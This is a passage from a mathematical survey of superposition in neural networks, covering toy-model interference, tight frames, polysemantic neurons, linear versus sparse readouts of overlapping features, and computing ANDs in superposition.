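$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_i\, (w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. For two equally important features in one dimension, the total simplifies to $1 + (1 - w_1^2 - w_2^2)^2$. Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of 1, which is the minimum. Storing both in opposite directions, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, gives a loss of 2, the same as storing neither.

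More generally, a linear reconstruction that passes through $m$ numbers can recover at most $m$ independent combinations of the features. It does best by keeping the principal components, the directions along which the importance-weighted data vary most. These are the $m$ most important features if the features are independent and equally variable, or mixtures of features if they are correlated. Making all the features equally sparser doesn't change this choice, because the squared error of a linear reconstruction depends only on averages, variances and correlations.

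With the ReLU, sparsity matters a great deal. When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. If the active feature has value 1, summing the loss over the choice of that feature gives

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

The interference term is now zero whenever $w_j \cdot w_i + b_j$ is negative. Directions more than 90 degrees apart therefore cause no error on these inputs, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

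In the earlier example $h = f_1 - f_2$, an antipodal pair in which each feature is 1 with probability $p$, the ReLU readout misses both features when they occur together, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$. Shi and colleagues compare this with keeping $f_1$ and always reading $f_2$ as 0, which gives an error of $p$. Guessing the average of $f_2$ instead lowers that error slightly, to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.0002 when the features share the dimension and 0.0099 when $f_2$ is dropped and its average guessed. Sharing gives the lower error of these two whenever $p$ is below one third.

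Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice by training many models with two features and one dimension, while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The models either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it opposite the first. The borders between these outcomes were sharp because each outcome has its own loss curve, and the best weights jump where two curves cross. Shi and colleagues describe another outcome, which Tom McGrath found in a version without biases. When both features are important and often active, their weights can both settle near $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the model stores roughly their sum and cannot separate them.

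*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) derives a similar rule for a quadratic toy model with independent features centred on zero. The most important features each get a full dimension, and the least important get none. Features in between share dimensions only if their kurtosis, $E[f^4]/E[f^2]^2$, exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis rises with sparsity. For example, a feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$, and otherwise 0, has kurtosis $1/p$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

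### How much overlap is unavoidable?

For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps satisfy

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The dot products form the $d \times d$ matrix $W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, because the directions span at most $m$ dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues equal $d/m$ and the rest are zero. That minimum is $m(d/m)^2 = d^2/m$. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves $d(d-m)/m$, the smallest possible sum of squared dot products between different directions. Mathematicians call an arrangement that reaches this minimum a tight frame.

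Five unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have the smallest possible total of squared dot products for five unit vectors in two dimensions. Each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.309, and two more distant vectors at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.809. The squares add up to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5 per vector and 7.5 in total. This equals the minimum for n unit vectors in d dimensions, n(n − d)/d, which is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5 here.

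*Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that if two neighbouring features are both 1, the model outputs 1.31 for each instead of 1. For two features 144 degrees apart, it outputs only 0.19 each. Even a single active feature causes errors, because its neighbours get 0.31 and ReLU lets positive numbers through. A negative bias can fix this. If every direction has squared length 1.447 and every bias is −0.447, the model outputs exactly 1 for a lone feature of value 1 and 0 for all the others. But it then outputs only 0.28 for a lone feature of value 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found a milder version of this compromise in their trained pentagons, which had a slightly negative bias and directions a little longer than 1.

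The lower bound uses squared overlaps, so it ignores their signs, which affect how much interference the ReLU removes. For four directions in a plane, two antipodal pairs at right angles have a total squared overlap of 4, the minimum. Directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees also have a total of 4, but three of their four nonzero overlaps are positive. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference in the first arrangement but only some of it in the second.

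To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues divide one direction among the features that overlap with it:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$, and a member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. These fractions can never add up to more than $m$. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

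| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Least total squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 7.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 13.33 |

Larger arrangements often split into these shapes, each in its own subspace perpendicular to the others, so features in different subspaces do not interfere. Five features in three dimensions, for example, form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this arrangement with directions for rock, paper and scissors in the plane and heads and tails on the remaining axis. The paper proves that when toy-model features use all the available capacity, each feature must belong to just one of these perpendicular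 subspaces, and the feature directions within each subspace form a tight frame.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to the toy model. That caution seems right, since their polygons depend on the features being equally important, equally sparse and independent. When they made one of the five pentagon features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement dropped that feature and placed the other four in two antipodal pairs.

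The lower bound on the average squared overlap between features does not depend on training, and it is small in high dimensions. For a million features in 4,000 dimensions, it is about 0.00025, which corresponds to a typical dot product of 0.016. If 20 other features are active with value 1 and the signs of their overlaps are random, the interference on a reading is typically about 0.07. If all million were active, it would be about 16.

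### Three directions in a plane

The features can be read back only if they are sparse, however well the directions are spread. The smallest example with more than one dimension has three unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. The features cannot be negative, and the readout is $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h)$ with no bias.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value $t$. The three dot products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and ReLU turns them into $t$, 0 and 0, so the recovery is exact for every $t$.

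If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The readout picks out the right features but halves their values. Subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and dividing by 1.5 recovers the original values, 1, 1 and 0. This method is exact for any values as long as at least one feature is absent.

When all three features have the same value, their contributions cancel and $h$ = 0. An input with no active features also gives $h$ = 0, so no readout, however large or well trained, can distinguish the two.

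*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same vector, because adding equal amounts of all three colours leaves the vector unchanged. Allowing mixtures of at most two of the three colours gives each mixture a distinct vector, but excludes salmon and white.

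### When does training keep every feature?

The polygons describe models with a few features active in a few dimensions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model on a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and an average of 50 active per input. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of nearly equal length and one with directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the model got wider, the first group grew steadily until it contained every feature. Guo and colleagues call this a transition from partial to full representation.

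Both phases involve superposition, since the number of represented features always exceeded the width. Guo and colleagues show why by taking a model without overlaps and adding one more feature opposite an existing one. This replaces an error that occurs whenever the new feature is active with one that occurs only when both features are active, which is the same tradeoff as between $p$ and $2p^2$.

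The transition also comes down to two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it brings interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the model gets wider. If $k$ features are active on average, the costs balance at a critical width of roughly

$$m^* \sim k \log \frac{d}{k},$$

up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265 times the constant. Doubling the total to 20,000 raises it by only 13%, but doubling the number active at once raises it by 74%. Above the critical width, the loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$.

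Some features in real data are more common than others. With this imbalance, the toy model takes longer to represent every feature, because it learns the rarest ones last. The imbalance also lowers the loss, because the model gives common features more of the space. The theory behind these results treats interference as Gaussian noise and assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it cannot be evidence for that hypothesis.

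A feature whose direction has appreciable length may still be read inaccurately. Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked when the toy model's readout is positive for exactly the features that are present, with every feature either 0 or 1. If the directions are close to a tight frame and no pair overlaps much, this works for almost all random sets of up to about $m/\log d$ active features. By this rule, $k$ active features would need a width of about $k \log d$, which agrees with the earlier result.

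Guaranteeing success on every possible set of active features is harder than succeeding on a random set. When all pairs of features overlap equally and the features outnumber the $m$ dimensions by more than one, the guarantee holds only up to about $\sqrt{m}$ active features. Ignoring constant factors, a 4,000-entry vector representing a million features could handle about 290 active features in the random case and 63 in the worst case. The worst-case limit is lower because in some unusual sets the interference adds up on one feature's reading.

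How much superposition a trained network has depends on the training procedure as well as the statistics of the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. With little weight decay, their toy model represented nearly all of its features, but with a lot it represented only about as many as it had dimensions.

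### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers originally used superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can also occur in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Suppose two neurons each store one feature, so that the activation is $(f_1, f_2)$. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

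$$\left( \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}} \right).$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers both values exactly. Polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinate axes, while superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change. The axes matter little in the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would give the same model. They matter more inside an MLP layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

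Some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs they counted as "different concepts" for a neuron shared a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may be responding to the word itself.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. The same group's research post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a variant of the toy model with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Random starting weights tie each feature slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the rest, and training amplifies the difference until only that neuron represents the feature. With $d$ features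 and $m$ neurons, any two features start out most strongly tied to the same neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights there have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU hides the interference, so training doesn't separate them. About $d^2/4m$ neurons should therefore end up with two features. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a network of 256 and 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula.

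Such a pair is in superposition by this report's definition, because its directions overlap and a ReLU recovers both features. But the overlap did not arise from a shortage of dimensions, and adding neurons is a poor way to remove it. Although one neuron per feature removes the shortage, chance collisions persist until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

Each training input in these experiments contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The researchers agreed that the result depends on using single-feature inputs, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together in practice. They had not measured how often features would have to appear together before the network gave them separate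 neurons.

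## When can a linear readout separate overlapping features?

If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, and no feature direction is a linear combination of the others, a linear readout can recover every feature exactly, however much the directions overlap. The pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) was an example. With more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover all the features exactly if they vary freely, so it can only approximate them. How close it comes depends on which features occur together and how many are active at once. It also depends heavily on the error measure, and several results that seem to contradict each other use different measures.

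### Scoring a readout

Prieto and colleagues score a readout on each feature separately. If $W$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions and $\psi$ is the readout, the score for feature $i$ is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{E\left[(f_i - \psi(Wf)_i)^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f_i)}.$$

The numerator is the readout's mean squared error over the data, and the denominator is the error of always guessing the feature's average. The researcher also picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The "stated accuracy" in the definitions of linear and non-linear superposition is a score of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A set of features is in superposition only if a single readout reaches that score for every feature in the set.

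Both parts of the fraction depend on the data, so the same directions can be in linear superposition on one dataset and in non-linear superposition on another. Dividing by the variance also makes the test very strict for rare features. A feature that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001, so a readout with a typical error of only 0.03 would score about 0.1.

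In the earlier example $h = f_1 - f_2$, the ReLU readout has a mean squared error of $p^2$ on each feature, and each feature has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the score is $1 - p/(1-p)$. This meets the tolerance when $p \leq \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 9% for a tolerance of 0.1. The best linear readout of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, and its error is $(f_1 + f_2)/2 - p$. The variance of this error is $p(1-p)/2$, half that of $f_1$, so the linear readout scores 0.5 for every $p$.

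If a linear probe reads a feature poorly, the feature may still be present, and the next layer may still be able to use it easily. A neuron that takes $h$ as input and applies ReLU computes a better readout in one step.

A linear probe can also look better than it is, because many researchers train probes as classifiers and report only their accuracy. The rule "feature 1 is present if $h$ is above 1/2" fails only when both features are present, so at $p$ = 0.01 it is right on 99.99% of inputs, compared with 99% for always answering "absent". The probe looks almost perfect because the threshold is a nonlinear step that serves the same purpose as the ReLU.

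The ceiling of one half is a special case of a more general limit. As Shi and colleagues explain, if $d$ uncorrelated features of equal variance share $m$ dimensions, every linear readout leaves at least $(d-m)/d$ of the total variance unexplained. Rescaling a feature doesn't change its $R^2$, so for uncorrelated features of any variance, the best linear $R^2$ scores add up to at most $m$. At a tolerance of 0.1, $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m/0.9$ uncorrelated features in linear superposition, about 11% more than there are dimensions. Making the features sparser doesn't raise this limit. By this measure, a linear readout can do much better only if the features are correlated.

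### Constructive interference

Suppose two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, always occur together, and a network stores both in one dimension with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$. When both features are 1, the activation $h$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and the reading for feature 1 is $w_1 h = 1$, the correct value. Half of this reading is the feature's own signal, $w_1^2 f_1 = 1/2$. The other half is interference from feature 2, and without it the reading would be too low.

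Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They show that a linear readout is exact whenever the features together vary in at most $m$ independent ways. The signal from feature $i$ then supplies a share $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ of its own reading, and interference from correlated features supplies the rest.

Two features that always occur together seem to be one feature, so the network has gained nothing. The answer is less clear for real features, which are only partly predictable from one another. The correlated features supply part of the reading, and the remaining variation causes errors, some of which a ReLU with a negative bias can remove. One model can use both the correlations and the ReLU, even for the same feature.

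Which one dominates depends partly on weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. To filter interference with a ReLU, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of represented features. A projection onto $m$ principal components needs a total of only $m$. For 10,000 features in 800 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 800. Weight decay therefore favours the constructive solution, and the narrower the layer, the greater the saving. (In the toy model of Liu, Liu and Gore, whose features were independent, strong weight decay simply removed most of the superposition.)

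Prieto and colleagues showed the effect of width using 12 artificial features correlated like the calendar months, so that each feature tends to occur with its neighbours in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU model arranged the feature directions in a circle, as a purely linear model did. Starting at six dimensions, the ReLU model had enough room to arrange the features in six antipodal pairs, and did so. With twelve, it gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, and the circle disappeared.

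### Ten thousand words in 800 dimensions

Real text has much messier correlations, but in a language model nobody knows the true list of features. Prieto and colleagues avoided this problem by using words as the features. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. They turned every stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each word that appeared in it. They trained the ReLU toy model on 1.6 million of these lists to compress each one into a short vector and rebuild it.

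The month names again formed a circle. In Wikipedia, "January" appears more often near "February" and "December" than near "August", and the two leading principal components of the month directions showed the same cycle as those of the raw word data. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular, so the months were in linear superposition. A circle lies in a plane, and two numbers could hardly determine twelve separate month values that accurately, so the month directions must also differ in dimensions that a plot of the circle leaves out.

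A linear readout could not recover most words. In a model with 800 dimensions and a threshold of $R^2 = 0.5$, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 presumably missed the threshold with either readout. The model therefore stored nearly six recoverable words per dimension, but fewer linearly readable words than it had dimensions. At this lenient threshold, 800 dimensions could hold up to 1,600 uncorrelated features in linear superposition, so the count of 522 alone is not evidence that correlations helped.

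Better evidence comes from comparing how well the model reconstructs a word with and without its usual context. If interference were only noise, a word should be easiest to recover when it appears alone. The model reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Related words raised the input to the "Beatles" output, and the negative bias and ReLU suppressed that output when those words appeared without "Beatles".

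"Christmas" is common enough to have a stronger signal of its own, but alone it produced a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the rest. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that usually appears near "barometric", context helped in every held-out sample.

It is debatable whether a model like this stores the word "Beatles" or partly infers it from the words that usually appear with it. A high $R^2$ can't settle this, because it averages over texts in which those other words are present. Meaningful geometry can't settle it either. When Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with an $R^2$ below 0.3, those words still formed clusters by topic. In a 200-dimensional model, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate areas within a larger science cluster, although the model could only partly reconstruct many of the words in them.

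The amount of text per sample also matters. When each list covered more text, fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear readout reproduced more of the ReLU model's output. Linearity here is therefore partly a property of how the researchers cut up the text. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles on a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer that they trained to list the words seen so far. All of these networks had the task of remembering words, which is only part of what a language model does. (Correlation is also not the only source of circles and maps, which can arise when a network represents a numerical value such as an angle or a city's coordinates.)

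### Unfamiliar combinations

A readout that relies on correlations may fail when they change. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the usual context for "Christmas" is missing.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studied this problem by withholding some combinations of features from training. In the simplest case, three features share two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 occur together in the training data, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 never do.

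A linear probe can classify all its training data correctly and still fail on a new combination of features. This can happen with the three directions from the previous section, which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the training activations are $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_2 + w_3$. The linear probe for feature 1 that separates them by the widest margin reads along $w_1 - w_3$. It gives 1.5 for the first and −1.5 for the second, but 0 for the new combination $w_1 + w_3$, which puts it exactly on the decision boundary. The probe detects "feature 1 and not feature 3", which was enough to separate the training data. A probe along $w_1$ would have given 0.5, −1 and 0.5, classifying all three combinations correctly, but its margin on the training data is narrower.

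Sometimes no linear probe classifies every input correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues let each active feature take any value between 0 and 1 and asked whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. When feature 2 is also active, the boundary between yes and no runs from $0.5\,w_1$ in the direction of $w_2$, and when feature 3 is active instead, it runs from the same point in the direction of $w_3$. The full boundary therefore has a corner at $0.5\,w_1$, so no straight line can match it.

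The recommended alternative is sparse coding, in which an algorithm searches separately for each input to find a small set of active features whose directions add up to the activation. In simulations with up to 500 features, a classifier trained on the recovered features reached 92% accuracy on the withheld combinations, against 83% for a linear probe on the activations. When the algorithm was given the true directions, the classifier reached about 97% at every size tested. But when the algorithm learned the directions from data, the classifier was less accurate than the linear probe in simulations with many more features, because the learned directions were poor.

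The gap between sparse coding and linear probes almost disappears on a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested both on eight text-classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Sparse coding averaged 95.79% and linear probes averaged 95.62%. However, the test texts resembled the training texts, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. It is still unknown whether linear probes on real models fail in the way the simulations suggest, which matters for anyone who hopes to use a probe to detect unusual behaviour.

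### How wide must the layer be?

Garg and colleagues require the linear readout to work for every combination of at most $k$ active features out of $d$, not just familiar ones. For all feature values between −1 and 1, the readout of each feature must be within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. They ask how small the width $m$ can be if one can choose both the feature directions and the readout vectors.

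A width of about $k^2 \log d$ is enough for a fixed error $\varepsilon$. If the feature directions have length 1 and no overlap larger than $\varepsilon/k$, and the readout uses the same directions, then at most $k$ active features interfere with any reading, and the total interference is at most $k \times \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$. Random directions have overlaps this small if the width is around $(\log d)/(\varepsilon/k)^2$, which equals $k^2 \log d/\varepsilon^2$.

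The harder part of the work by Garg and colleagues is a proof that no cleverer design does much better. The dot products between all readout vectors and all feature directions form a $d \times d$ matrix, whose rank is at most $m$. A low-rank matrix with entries near 1 on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. If $m$ is too small, every sizeable group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. A counting argument then shows that some single readout suffers this much interference from $2k$ different features. At least $k$ of those have the same sign, and an input that activates just these $k$ features pushes the reading off by more than $\varepsilon$. The required width is therefore at least of order

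$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{d}{k}.$$

This lower bound holds for a fixed $\varepsilon$ between $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/d}$ and 1/2. With $k = 20$ active features among $d = 10^6$, $\varepsilon$ must be above 0.2. Garg and colleagues mainly have in mind cases where $k$ is at most on the order of $\log d$.

The sparse methods do much better. One of them, basis pursuit, comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every $k$-sparse list exactly at a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. Three vectors 120 degrees apart are not suitable, because they cancel when their features are equally active and no method can undo that.

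For a million features, with natural logarithms and all constant factors (including $1/\varepsilon^2$) set to 1, the formulas give these widths:

| Active features | One linear map, sufficient: $k^2 \log d$ | One linear map, necessary: $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ | Sparse optimisation: $k \log(d/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,382 | 500 | 115 |
| 20 | 5,526 | 1,445 | 216 |
| 100 | 138,155 | 20,000 | 921 |

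Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the last two figures in the bottom row with a typical transformer width of 4,096, which is ample for sparse optimisation but far too small for a linear readout. The comparison helps show how the two requirements grow, but it is shaky as a claim about actual transformers, because the missing constants can easily exceed ten, and 100 active features is well above $\log d$, which is about 14 here.

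Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout would not lower the requirement much. For features that are either 0 or 1, they prove the same lower bound even if the reading only has to exceed a threshold exactly when the feature is present. An increasing function such as ReLU cannot reverse the order of two readings, so if the readings can be separated after a ReLU, a threshold on the linear reading could already separate them. Basis pursuit does better because it solves for all the features together. Once it has assigned part of the activation to one feature, that part no longer interferes with the others.

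This result is compatible with the earlier limit on linear superposition because the two use different error measures. Garg and colleagues conclude that the number of linearly accessible features can grow exponentially with the width, whereas under the earlier limit the $R^2$ scores of uncorrelated features can add up to no more than $m$. An error of 0.1 may be within the tolerance Garg and colleagues allow, but for a feature that is 1 on one input in ten thousand and 0 otherwise, it is ten times the feature's standard deviation, so the $R^2$ is very poor. The error is harmless if a threshold follows the readout. The same feature can therefore be linearly accessible in the sense of Garg and colleagues and in non-linear superposition in the sense of Prieto and colleagues, so a claim that features are "linearly readable" means little unless it specifies the error measure.

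Garg and colleagues also show that a linear readout can separate features whose directions are nearly parallel. Their construction starts with a set of nearly perpendicular directions, then adds one long vector $a$ to every feature direction and another long vector $b$, perpendicular to $a$, to every readout vector. This makes the feature directions nearly parallel to one another and each readout vector nearly perpendicular to the direction of the feature it recovers. The readout still works because $a$ and $b$ contribute almost nothing to the dot products between feature and readout vectors. The construction needs long vectors and is impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. Without that restriction, a small angle between two feature directions doesn't show that a linear readout would confuse them.

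### Typical inputs

The requirement that a readout work on every combination is severe. It covers the input whose $k$ active features all push one reading the same way, so that their interference grows in proportion to $k$. On a typical input, some push up and others push down. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, note that the interference is then only of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ for all $d$ features at once adds a factor of $\log d$, which leads to a width of order $k \log d$ instead of $k^2 \log d$. (The rule that Ivanitskiy and colleagues derived for a readout with a ReLU has the same form.)

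Vompa gives the linear version with explicit constants. If the directions are random and have no connection with which $k$ features are active, then without noise a width of

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

keeps the interference on every feature's reading below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Take 20 active features among a million, an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%. The formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination, needs about 103,000 for the same $\varepsilon$ if the construction itself may fail with probability 1%. By Vompa's formula, a width of 4,096 is enough for 26 active features. Both figures are sufficient widths, and the true requirements may be lower. In Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features and between 64 and 512 dimensions, a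 less cautious estimate based on the normal distribution closely matched the actual failure rate when failures were rare.

The lower requirement comes with a weaker guarantee, which applies to a set of active features chosen before the random directions. Once the directions are in place, the readout will fail on some other sets, and an adversary who knows the directions could look for those sets.

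Trained networks probably fall between these cases, because their inputs are not adversarial but their feature directions depend on the data. In the bag-of-words models, related words had similar directions and tended to appear in the same texts, so their interference often had the same sign and did not cancel as random interference would. This helps when the related feature is present, but pushes the reading towards a false positive when it is absent, as in an article about John Lennon that never names the Beatles. A threshold or negative bias has to suppress this interference, and neither the random-direction formula nor the worst-case bound predicts how often that works. Vompa acknowledges that how far language models rely on linear access is unknown.

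### Superposition without a ReLU

Superposition can occur without a nonlinear function applied to each output separately. Researchers sometimes conclude otherwise because Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model stored more features than dimensions only when it had a ReLU. Through constructive interference, however, a purely linear model can rebuild correlated features from fewer dimensions than there are features. Roe and Goldstein describe another exception in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, which depends on the training objective and not on correlations.

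They trained a toy model with 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature had some chance of also being present, with a value of at most 0.1, and over 99% of examples contained at least one of these distractors. The loss included only the error on the target's output.

The trained model gave each of the 100 features a direction in the plane. Roe and Goldstein tested it by feeding in one feature at a time and checking whether that feature's output was the largest. It was the largest for 31 features in the run they show, and for more than 50 when distractors were rarer.

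A linear readout can pass the test because the right output only has to be the largest. If 100 directions of length 1 were spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours would be 3.6 degrees apart. A lone feature of value 1 would produce a reading of 1 on its own output and 0.998 on each neighbour's, so the right output would be the largest by only 0.002. If a neighbouring direction were 1% longer, its output would be 1.008 and the answer would be wrong, the kind of mistake Roe and Goldstein saw.

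Under Prieto and colleagues' definitions, these 100 features would not count as being in superposition with a linear readout. The outputs for absent features are far from zero, and if the features were uncorrelated, their average linear $R^2$ could not exceed 2/100. Commenters on the post similarly argued that storing features is easy if the loss does not penalize false readings. One reported that his team had tried nearly the same loss and found that it made the task unrealistically easy. Roe and Goldstein concede that their loss contains a hidden selection step, which acts as a nonlinearity.

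The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute their narrower point that the nonlinearity need not act on each output separately. A comparison between outputs can also make overlapping directions usable. Language models compare outputs in at least one place, the final softmax, which takes in logits for a vocabulary that is usually much larger than the width of the residual stream. A high logit for a wrong token does little harm if the right token's logit is higher. But training, unlike Roe and Goldstein's loss, penalises a small gap between the two, because a wrong token with nearly the same logit gets almost as much probability as the right one.

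## Does adding features together explain how new ones are computed?

Addition can explain how one vector stores both "the text is in French" and "the text mentions cats", but not how a network detects texts with both features. That requires a nonlinear function somewhere between the two stored features and the new one. In theory, a layer can compute far more of these combinations than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition, but it has been harder to show that trained networks do this.

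### Why AND is not a sum

Let A and B be features with value 0 or 1. The feature "A and B" is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum plus a constant, $c + aA + bB$, can compute it. The sum would have to be 0 when neither feature is present, so $c = 0$. It would also have to be 0 when only one is present, so $a = b = 0$. But then it would be 0 when both are present, instead of 1. The sum fails because it has no interaction between A and B, while "A and B" has an interaction of 1. The closest weighted sum, $(A + B)/2 - 1/4$, is off by 1/4 in all four cases.

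A linear readout of a sum of feature directions is itself a weighted sum of the features, so it has the same limit. The ReLU unit from the first section, with its threshold at 1, removes this limit because $\text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ is exactly "A and B".

A linear classifier does better than a linear readout here, because the rule "A + B is above 1.5" is right in all four cases. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, explain why separability by a threshold is too weak a standard for a theory of computation. The margin between inputs with a feature and inputs without it can be arbitrarily small, and if two features are separable only in this sense, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND separable. They therefore require each readout to come within $\varepsilon$ of the true value on every input, the error measure that Garg and colleagues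 also used.

Elhage and colleagues gave the first small example of trained neurons sharing a computation, in a network that computed the absolute value of each feature. A separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, since $|f| = \text{ReLU}(f) + \text{ReLU}(-f)$. When inputs were sparse, the network shared its neurons among features instead. Shi and colleagues describe one trick that made this possible. When one feature wrongly raised another feature's output, a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

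### Every pair from random subsets

Hänni and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among $d$ features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. Their construction uses fewer by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron's output is then the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if none is active. You read "A and B" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

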